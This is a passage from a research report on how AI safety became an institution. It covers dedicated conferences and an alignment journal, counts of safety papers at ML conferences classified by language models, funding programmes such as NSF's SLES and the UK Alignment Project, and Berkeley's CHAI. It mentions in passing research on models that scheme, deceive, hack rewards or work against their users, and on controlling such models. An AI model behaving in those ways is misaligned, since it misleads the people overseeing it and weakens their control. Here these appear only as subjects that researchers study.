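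That meeting was free but by invitation only. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract, and the intended audience included government, industry and the media. This made it more like scientific meetings in other disciplines than a typical computer-science conference.

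The second conference took place in Paris on 24–26 February 2026, according to DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The programme was broad and included a session on human rights and democratic values, described in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, that would have suited an AI ethics conference equally well.

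The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first held in early 2018, is a much earlier candidate if a conference shared with ethics counts. In the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the organisers gave the aim as AI that is "safe and beneficial for everyone". However, safety was only one of several purposes and was not in the conference's name.

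### A journal for alignment

Alignment researchers also began planning their own journal. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) proposed to publish mainly theoretical work that needs more careful checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to do well at a machine-learning conference. One example is a paper that improves no benchmark score.

The founders set out the case more fully in *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), arguing that alignment "does not yet have a good home at other conferences". They say the main conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and have rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. They also say that workshops filter papers badly and don't provide the formal publications that academic careers require, and that online venues such as the Alignment Forum are fast, but only the most popular posts get expert scrutiny.

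The founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500–2,000 per paper and to have one reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. They tried a cheaper version of both ideas for the reviewed proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting in the ILIAD series of alignment conferences.

The founders have an interest in finding a gap for their journal to fill, but they have persuaded some prominent researchers. *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) names Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, as an adviser, and Hadfield-Menell is a senior editor. By about September 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open to everyone in October, so it is too new to count as an established venue. One reader of the first announcement objected to the name because much of the intended content is theoretical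 AI safety that has little to do with giving a system the right values.

### Which venue counts as the first

The waits in the table run from the ICML workshop of June 2016.

| What counts as a venue of its own | First example | First occurrence | Wait | Sustained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conference with safety among its aims | AIES | Early 2018 | Under 2 years | Yes; AAAI still listed it in 2026 |
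| A track on safety and robustness | AAAI's Safe and Robust AI track | February 2023 | 6 years 7 months | Only if the alignment track is its successor |
| A stand-alone conference named for safety | IASEAI | February 2025 | 8 years 7 months | Too early to tell; second edition in February 2026 |
| A track on alignment | AAAI's alignment track | February 2025 | 8 years 8 months | Too early to tell; third edition due in February 2027 |
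| A conference on alignment alone | ILIAD series | By 2025 | About 9 years at most | Too early to tell |
| A journal on alignment alone | Alignment Journal | Invited submissions in 2026 | About 10 years | Too early to tell |

February 2025, when IASEAI first met, is the best date for AI safety's first dedicated conference. A track at another conference doesn't qualify, because the host's organisers decide whether it continues and can change its subject, as AAAI's did twice in three years. AIES doesn't qualify either, because a dedicated conference should meet under the field's own name. IASEAI also covers ethics, but rejecting it for that would be inconsistent, since FAccT and SaTML are broader than fairness and robustness.

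The starting date is also debatable. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, unlike SafeAI, did not have safety in its title, and measuring from SafeAI's first edition in January 2019 would shorten the wait for IASEAI to six years. But the content of the 2016 workshops, their sponsors and their overlap with *Concrete Problems* all support the earlier date. That series lasted little more than a year, but the events that began in 2019 sustained safety workshops as a whole.

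As with robustness, AI safety may have been late to get its own conference more because it fits well within the main conferences than because it grew slowly. With a separate venue, safety researchers could even lose the audience they most want to influence. AI safety's early organisers chose to work inside the main conferences. The AAAI track continues that approach, and most of the cities that hosted FAR.AI's workshops have also hosted NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in recent years.

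This explanation works better for experiments on robustness, testing and monitoring, which fit the usual form of a machine-learning paper, than for theoretical alignment or work that combines technical research with policy, which fit it poorly. The Alignment Journal's rules make the same distinction, since its editors will normally decline benchmark papers, as well as studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. The late arrival of IASEAI and the journal is therefore better evidence of slow institutionalization in theory and policy than in experimental research.

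## AI safety's share of papers at the main conferences

The papers that the main machine-learning conferences accept are a good test of how well safety researchers' choice to work within those conferences has succeeded. A topic's share of accepted papers is a better measure than its raw count, because the conferences have grown so fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic could have grown tenfold over that decade without increasing its share.

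### From 9 papers to 999

A count from August 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They also covered AAAI, three language-processing conferences and three ethics conferences, including FAccT and AIES.

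| Year | Accepted papers, three conferences | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety share at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
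| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet met. The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS would probably not change the figure much.

Safety papers were still rare in 2023, seven years after the first workshops. Their share then nearly tripled in one year. The most likely cause is the release of chatbots used by millions of people, since the topics that grew most were attacks on language models and ways of training them to behave well.

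The two counts match closely, but they are far from independent. They cover many of the same papers, use models from the same family and define safety in nearly the same way, so a flaw in that definition would affect both.

AI ethics started with a much larger share of papers than AI safety and stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, according to Silva and Oduro. Safety passed it for the first time in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. These figures slightly understate safety's size relative to fairness, because almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy.

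They count 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination alone over the six years, compared with 2,182 on safety. Fairness stayed near 40 percent of ethics research, or 2 to 3 percent of all papers each year. Safety must therefore have passed fairness by 2024, about eight years after the first safety workshop. It is too early to apply the three-year test to either crossing.

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, so safety did not grow by displacing ethics research. But safety researchers publish in different places from ethics researchers. Ninety-seven percent of safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 in six years appeared at the three ethics conferences.

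### How a language model sorts the papers

Keyword searches are unreliable for classifying papers by topic because "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" is often a statistical term unrelated to prejudice. Silva and Oduro instead wrote definitions and had a language model apply them to each title and abstract.

They did this in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash screened all 69,290 papers. They told it to keep doubtful cases as safety or ethics, because they could remove a wrongly kept paper later but would not recheck the papers it dropped. The screen kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety.

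A later version of the model reread those papers using a much longer prompt that covered borderline cases, such as attacks on different kinds of model. The model gave each paper a 1 if safety or ethics was a side note, a 2 if it was one of two equal goals and a 3 if it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded every paper that scored 1. That left 2,182 safety papers, or 69 percent of the candidates, and 4,226 ethics papers.

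To check the labels, they ran a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of the decisions to keep or drop a paper. High agreement can be deceptive, however, because two raters who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they understand the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

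A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the screen, which is very good. On whether a concern was central enough, the models agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 72 percent of papers by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable when most papers get the same label, was higher, at 0.79.

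One of the two researchers then checked every disagreement by hand, making 131 judgements on 124 papers, and sided with the study's own label in 96 cases, including 29 of the 34 about centrality. On the screening step, the researcher sided with the second model in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study had kept a paper it should have dropped, and the second reading is meant to remove such papers.

This is a decent check, but nobody examined the papers on which both models agreed, so a mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed. The three-conference count includes no agreement statistics, although its compilers published the model's reasoning for every paper.

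### How much the definition matters

Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, to cover misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They took this definition from the frameworks in which leading AI developers list the dangers they would act on. Under their rules, a paper on prompts that fool a chatbot counts as safety, while one on altered stop signs that fool a car's camera counts as reliability because the model performs only one task.

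In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller count robustness in any kind of model as safety. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety keywords included "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation". In a trial, the safety list matched 41 percent of unrelated papers, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove the false matches.

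Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Safety and ethics look about the same size between 2020 and 2025, even though Roytburg and Miller had no ICML or NeurIPS data for 2025, the year safety was largest. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same years.

Silva and Oduro traced the difference by matching 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety met the narrower definition. Another 31 percent were classed as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning, including papers on "conservative" reinforcement learning, which use safety terms in another sense. The two studies agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers. Counts of ethics research therefore depend much less on who classifies the papers,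 and the safety counts are the less reliable side of any comparison of growth between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller's checks are also weaker than they appear. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators. But the annotators agreed on 111 of 120 decisions, which is exactly 0.925, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance.

How strictly papers are counted affects the measured growth rate as well as the total. According to Silva and Oduro, the share of papers that passed the screen was 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. They take this as evidence that the upward trend is real, and it is. But the gap also means that the share passing the screen rose only about fourfold, from roughly 2 percent in 2020 to roughly 8 percent in 2025, while the final share rose thirteenfold. Both rose by about six percentage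 points. The gain in points is therefore much safer to quote than a multiple, which depends heavily on how many borderline papers are counted in the early years, when there were few safety papers of any kind.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research for policymakers, defines AI safety more broadly than Roytburg and Miller do. It includes all work on making systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few side effects, which would cover helping a medical model cope with an unfamiliar hospital scanner. Even so, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes safety as a much smaller share of research than other AI subfields in both the United States and China.

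### Who works with whom

Definitions matter less if safety and ethics researchers are visibly separate groups. Roytburg and Miller tested this with a network of 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection, linking any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined authors in the same field. They did not get such a high figure when they shuffled the field labels at random or rewired the links.

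The number needs careful reading, because 51 percent of these authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller describe the links as joining people who work exclusively on safety with people who work exclusively on ethics. That cannot be quite right. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so someone who has used only safety keywords can't have written with someone who has used only ethics keywords. The links between the fields must come from authors who have used both, whom the calculation probably assigns to the field they lean towards.

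Roytburg and Miller's other measurements show a weaker divide. They could connect 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field and 15 percent of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, perhaps because ethics is a loose collection of subjects.

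Researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field, which justifies measuring the growth of safety and ethics separately. The two fields may still have contact, since researchers can read and cite work by people they never write with.

### What safety papers are about

Three topics make up 72 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest, with 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422. Alignment training, which uses methods such as human feedback to make a model behave as intended, has 398.

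The dangers most prominent in public debate about AI safety are nearly absent. Silva and Oduro group four topics together here:

- **Scheming and deception**, in which a model hides what it is doing: 14 papers.
- **Tests for dangerous capabilities**, such as skill at hacking: 11 papers.
- **Control**, which means keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its users: 2 papers.
- **Biological risk**: 1 paper.

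The four topics account for 28 papers, or 1.3 percent. This share probably understates how much researchers care about catastrophe. It excludes 113 papers on scalable oversight, which becomes more important as systems become more capable than their supervisors. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would normally appear. In the three-conference count, which runs into 2026, the same four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3 percent, which is still a small part of the field.

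The mix of safety topics has changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while research on attacking or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a goal-directed system reasons and decides, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Silva and Oduro's figures show a slight rise in the number of these papers, from 6 to about 8, although they say the topic almost disappeared. Its share fell because other safety research at these conferences grew much faster, which fits the complaint that led to the Alignment Journal.

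The early percentages are based on a few dozen papers a year, so a slightly different rule for counting robustness papers is enough to change which topic is largest. Silva and Oduro put interpretability at more than half of safety research in 2020, whereas in the three-conference count adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2023.

Safety papers also study harm differently from ethics papers. About 94 percent of safety papers measure results automatically, and about 1 percent involve a study of people. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Silva and Oduro tested whether AI safety deals with racism, especially against Black people, and concluded that it does not. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community.

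The researchers' definitions normally class papers on social bias as ethics, which explains part of this result. They acknowledge the problem and also coded the language of each abstract separately from the paper's class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Papers showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English also used the language of ethics, even though such filters are a safety technique.

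Even the largest safety topic, the detailed study of models' inner workings, has critics within the field. In *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026), an interpretability researcher recounts a conversation with Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at Harvard, who considers such work one of the least effective routes to safety. The researcher found this surprisingly convincing, and describes a literature full of interesting studies that, for example, find a pattern inside one model that correlates with cheating.

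Silva and Oduro count interpretability papers as safety research if they give general insight into how models reason, even when they study only toy models. Including such papers is largely a matter of choice, but safety's share grows either way. Without any interpretability papers, their figures still show a rise from about 0.2 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 4.3 percent in 2025.

### Newcomers, or a looser label

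The compilers of the three-conference count also listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for their names in the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements. They used a language model to check each match and rule out passing mentions. The list included the big AI companies, and Google DeepMind appeared most often, on 107 papers. OpenAI appeared on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48.

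In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56 percent) had a link of this kind, compared with 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. The 2019 figure is based on so few papers that one more or less would move it by 11 points. The combined figure for all the earlier years, roughly a third, is a more reliable baseline. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and their texts for ICML 2026 were incomplete, but neither problem looks large enough to explain a fall by half from that baseline.

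One explanation is that researchers outside the original community have taken up its problems. Papers with a link to the founders' institutions rose thirtyfold between 2019 and 2026, but papers from everyone else grew faster. Something similar may be happening in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese safety research, counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups there are at universities.

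The other explanation is that researchers now use the label more loosely. Some who once would have called their work security or explainable AI may now call it safety, because funders and reviewers like the word. The mix of topics makes this plausible, since finding prompts that break a chatbot is useful to any company selling one. The compilers considered scoring papers by relevance to extreme risks, but decided that language models judged this too poorly.

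Each count applied the same definition to every year, so any loosening of the term "safety" must have come from how researchers write. Silva and Oduro provide some evidence against such loosening. The model classified safety as a central aim in a quarter or less of the candidate safety papers from 2020, but in more than three-quarters of those from 2025. That share should have fallen if researchers were merely attaching a fashionable word to unrelated work. Fashion could still have affected the result, however, because the model was given only titles and abstracts, and an author can easily rewrite an abstract to put safety first.

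Wider adoption probably explains most of the growth, but most newcomers work on problems they can study with a language model and an automatic score, and few have taken up scheming or control.

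## Public and philanthropic research funding

Grants can draw researchers to problems they would otherwise not study, such as scheming and AI control. Private donors were already supporting AI safety research in the 2000s, and the Future of Life Institute began awarding research grants in 2015. The clearest early public programme is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which NSF launched in February 2023. Most of the researchers it funded work on robots, vehicles and other control systems, so its launch is a better marker of when public funding began for safety engineering than for alignment.

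### What NSF asked for

NSF posted its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023. The agency planned to spend $20 million on about 18 awards over two financial years, with proposals due in May 2023 and January 2024. Its partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to distribute to research projects, a quarter of the programme's planned budget. This public programme was therefore partly funded by philanthropy. NSF's fairness programme had also received outside funding, from Amazon. Open Philanthropy's staff could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

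A learning-enabled system is any system with a component that learns from data, such as a delivery robot or a large model on which other companies build products. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety would mean for the whole system and under what conditions it would hold. For a delivery robot, safety might mean never hitting a pedestrian, provided the pavement is dry and nobody runs at the robot. Applicants also had to propose a way to check how far the system met that standard, and then test it. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million, but the larger projects had to include experiments on a working system.

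NSF's requirements did not exclude alignment. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent, which would include reward hacking, and it invited work on the internal logic of models. But the requirements favoured subjects where engineers had already defined safety precisely. It is much easier to specify that a car must not hit anyone than that a chatbot must not mislead anyone. NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which would exclude most work on breaking chatbots' safeguards.

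### Eleven projects, two of them on generative AI

On 31 October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Eight were about autonomous machines, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Another, at Wisconsin, was about detecting data unlike a model's training data. The other two were mainly about generative AI.

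*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes an example of this engineering work at the University of Pennsylvania. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to test their methods on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. They would first train it for every difficulty they could foresee, including the worst ones. Once in use, the robot would have to recognise when it had met something new and decide how much risk to take to learn about it. The researchers would then use what it had learned to design the next version.

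Matni also wanted a way to measure which data are most useful for safety. For example, a robot could learn much more from one slip on an oily patch than from a whole day of walking on flat ground.

This is good safety engineering that deals with distributional shift, but it relies on learning from failures. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said. Nobody could reasonably take that attitude to the severe harms that AI safety is meant to prevent, because there may be no second attempt.

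Another project, at Nebraska and Augusta, aimed to verify the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain surroundings. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards. The team wanted methods to determine whether a system is safe and measure how safe it is. According to the abstract on FindGrants, a site that copies grant records, the researchers would use small self-driving cars as a testbed. The abstract also credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy, whose stated interest was in risks from advanced AI.

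The two generative AI projects came closer to that interest. Harvard's project aimed to provide mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team at UCLA and Illinois planned to verify and enforce limits on what such systems generate, and its aims included alignment with human values.

### The second round

NSF does not seem to have announced a total for the second round, but it did make awards. University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records a grant of $1,499,417, almost the maximum, for robots that help older people keep living at home. The grant started on 30 August 2024. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists two more projects running from October 2024 to September 2027. One tests self-driving software in near-collisions.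 The other is described in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025), which proposes to monitor learning systems for unsafe behaviour and keep them safe as they adapt.

The best evidence for the number of second-round SLES awards comes from a meeting of grant-holders in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. About ten of these talks match no first-round project, which suggests that NSF made about ten second-round awards, close to the nine it had planned.

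Half of the ten talks were about robots, vehicles or control. For instance, *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) dealt with groups of machines that share a road or a warehouse, or work together to prevent wildfires. Two other talks seem closer to alignment, judging by their titles. Daniel Brown spoke about learning a reward with high-confidence guarantees, and Sandhya Saisubramanian spoke about aligning an agent's norms with people's.

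One talk was about editing large models directly. Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, starts with a pre-trained model and several copies, each given further training on a different task. Subtracting the original model's parameters from those of copy *i* leaves a "task vector", which represents what the copy learned:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre

Adding a weighted mix of these vectors to the original produces a single model with several skills:

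θ_m = θ_pre + Σ αᵢτᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1. Zhao then looks for a small set of parameters that carries each skill. If developers could find such a set for a dangerous skill, they might be able to remove it without changing the rest of the model.

Judging by titles and summaries, about five of roughly 21 projects in the two rounds were about alignment or the safety of large models. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reported that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or research on computer-controlled physical systems, so the organisers of the Philadelphia meeting invited language-processing and machine-learning researchers to broaden the discussion. The paper also argued that governments should fund safety research because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it less priority. By then, more than a year had passed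 since the last SLES deadline.

### No successor at NSF

NSF's plan covered only the 2023 and 2024 financial years. According to HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a copy of the federal grants listing, the call for proposals closed on 16 January 2024, less than a year after NSF first posted it.

NSF archives some calls because it has updated them, so an archived call does not necessarily mean that the programme is over. In the archived call for *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, for example, NSF directs applicants to a newer version. NSF has also archived *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, but mentions no newer call there.

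NSF has funded related subjects, but no programme that looks like a replacement for SLES. It offered planning grants for test beds where researchers could try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. With philanthropic partners, it also gave more than $18 million to 44 teams working on the ethical and social effects of new technologies. NSF and other agencies put $140 million into seven general AI research institutes, seven times the SLES budget.

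SLES had stopped taking applications before NSF began cancelling grants in 2025, so the cancellations did not end the programme, though they could have ended individual projects. In April 2025 NSF cancelled around 430 grants worth $328 million, some of them for AI research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By late May the total was over 1,700, including nearly 200 at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* counts 65 computing grants among those UCLA lost.

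Harvard and UCLA held the two first-round awards for generative AI, so the cuts fell heavily on the universities whose SLES work was closest to alignment. It is unclear whether the cuts affected those two awards. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks lost grants, noted in May 2026 that NSF had not updated its public list of terminated grants since June 2025, and that suspensions do not appear in public records. In April 2026, NSF had suspended 18 more grants at Berkeley, a partner in two first-round SLES projects.

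Starting a new programme would also have been difficult. Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* reports that grant-making was slow after a 43-day government shutdown and that 33 proposals linked to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale had stalled. The White House denied acting against the four universities.

### Philanthropy came first

Private grants for AI safety began before the field's first workshops. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest philanthropic funder by far.

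Its direct grants could be much closer to alignment than the money it sent through NSF. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records a $1 million grant in January 2024, about the same as an average SLES award. It funded Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal representations of their users, and of themselves as separate agents. A model that represents itself this way could, in principle, reason about its own interests.

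In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million within months, twice the SLES budget. Around the same time, Schmidt Sciences, a science funder started by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 safety projects.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports initial funding of about $20 million and notes that the announcement came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. The project matched AI safety more closely than SLES had. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The first question is about control, which few papers at the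 main conferences address.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 after expert review, or about one in 13 of all applications.

By the time UK AISI announced the awards in early 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees could also get computing time, including a share of up to £5 million in cloud credits, and help from the institute's researchers, according to DIGIT.

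Many of the projects bring in ideas from outside machine learning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Current methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let researchers steer training away from misaligned ones.

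LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible, since a system with few goals has less reason to deceive anyone.

In March 2026, UK AISI expected to open applications for a second round that summer. By August, it wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

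### Computing from Nvidia

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain. The computing is mainly for academic work on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's abilities and its safety must advance together, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

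One year of Nvidia's compute commitment is nominally worth more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project, about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. However, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia is providing computing capacity rather than grants. British cloud companies are to supply it, but Nvidia had not yet decided which ones or on what terms. Groups led by Oxford and University College London will take part, along with Imperial College.

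Academics who want to run experiments on large models need computing, but it does not pay their salaries. The pledge's stated value also depends on how Nvidia and its partners price time on Nvidia's own chips. Comparing the pledge with cash grants therefore probably overstates its worth.

### Depending on one funder

People in the field have worried about relying on Open Philanthropy. If its priorities change, whole lines of research could lose their funding at once. Its staff's views about which problems matter can become the field's views, and researchers may hesitate to criticise an organisation that pays them. Even a rich funder can disappear suddenly, as the FTX Future Fund did. It became a major source of safety grants in 2022 and collapsed the same year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose profits funded it.

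A common argument is that private donors funded AI safety sooner than public agencies would have, and the dates support this. The Future of Life Institute made its awards more than seven years before the SLES call. NSF and DARPA did not announce their fairness and robustness programmes until 2019, and they were very unlikely to fund AI safety, a more speculative subject, before then. Philanthropy therefore probably brought the work forward by at least four years.

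SLES also suggests that public agencies would have funded different work. Because NSF used its usual peer review and demanded precise guarantees, Open Philanthropy's $5 million had the approval of a national science agency, but most of the programme went to established engineering fields. A single funder with firm views could pay for alignment research before it was considered respectable.

That was a good reason to rely on one funder in 2015, but it is a weaker one now that other money is available. Coefficient Giving is not among the named partners in the Alignment Project. The project's backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several smaller philanthropies, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI alone provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. With Nvidia's pledge as well, British safety research could come to depend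 less on one foundation and more on companies with a commercial interest in its findings. UK AISI's role in choosing the projects offers some protection, as long as the institute can afford to continue without any one company.

### Whether public funding has lasted

The waits in the table run from the ICML workshop of June 2016.

| Funding | First announced | Amount | Wait | Sustained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
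| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | About $7 million in the first round | Before the workshop | Yes, if later philanthropic grants count |
| SLES | February 2023 | $20 million planned | 6 years 8 months | No; last known awards in autumn 2024 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million in the first round | 9 years 1 month | Too early to tell; second round unlikely in 2026 |
| Nvidia's pledge | October 2026 | Computing worth $250 million over five years | 10 years 3 months | Too early to tell |

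SLES fails the three-year test, because its last known awards came about 19 months after its call. NSF's fairness programme narrowly passed, because the agency was still making new awards three years after the first call. Some SLES projects have money until 2027, but only new awards count towards the test.

Public funding has a stronger claim to be a sustained milestone if the two programmes are counted together, as the safety workshops were. UK AISI announced its 60 awards about three years after the SLES call, so governments were still paying for new safety research. But this treats American work on robots and British work on alignment as the same line of funding, and neither country has a further round of its programme open. Public funding for AI safety is therefore better classed as a first occurrence than as a sustained milestone.

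The date of AI safety's first public funding also depends on which programme is counted. AI safety received public money about two and a half years later than fairness if SLES counts, and nearly five years later if only a programme aimed mainly at alignment does.

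## University centres, posts, courses and textbooks

Grants usually last a few years, but a university can keep a subject going for decades by employing people to study and teach it. AI safety got its first dedicated university centre in August 2016, two months after the ICML workshop, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Several more centres have followed, but they have mostly brought together professors who already had jobs. Organisations outside universities do much of the training that PhD programmes provide in other sciences.

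### Berkeley's centre

Stuart Russell, who leads CHAI, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard introduction to AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Open Philanthropy hoped a centre would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and would establish the subject as part of machine learning. It was also following the example of earlier field-builders.

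One of the centre's planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. A robot that watched people tidy kitchens might learn, without being told, that they care about not breaking plates. This is difficult because people are inconsistent. If someone keeps missing the last bus and walking home, a machine might wrongly infer that she enjoys walking. Russell therefore also planned to study how inconsistency and limited thinking time affect what can be learned about people's values from their behaviour.

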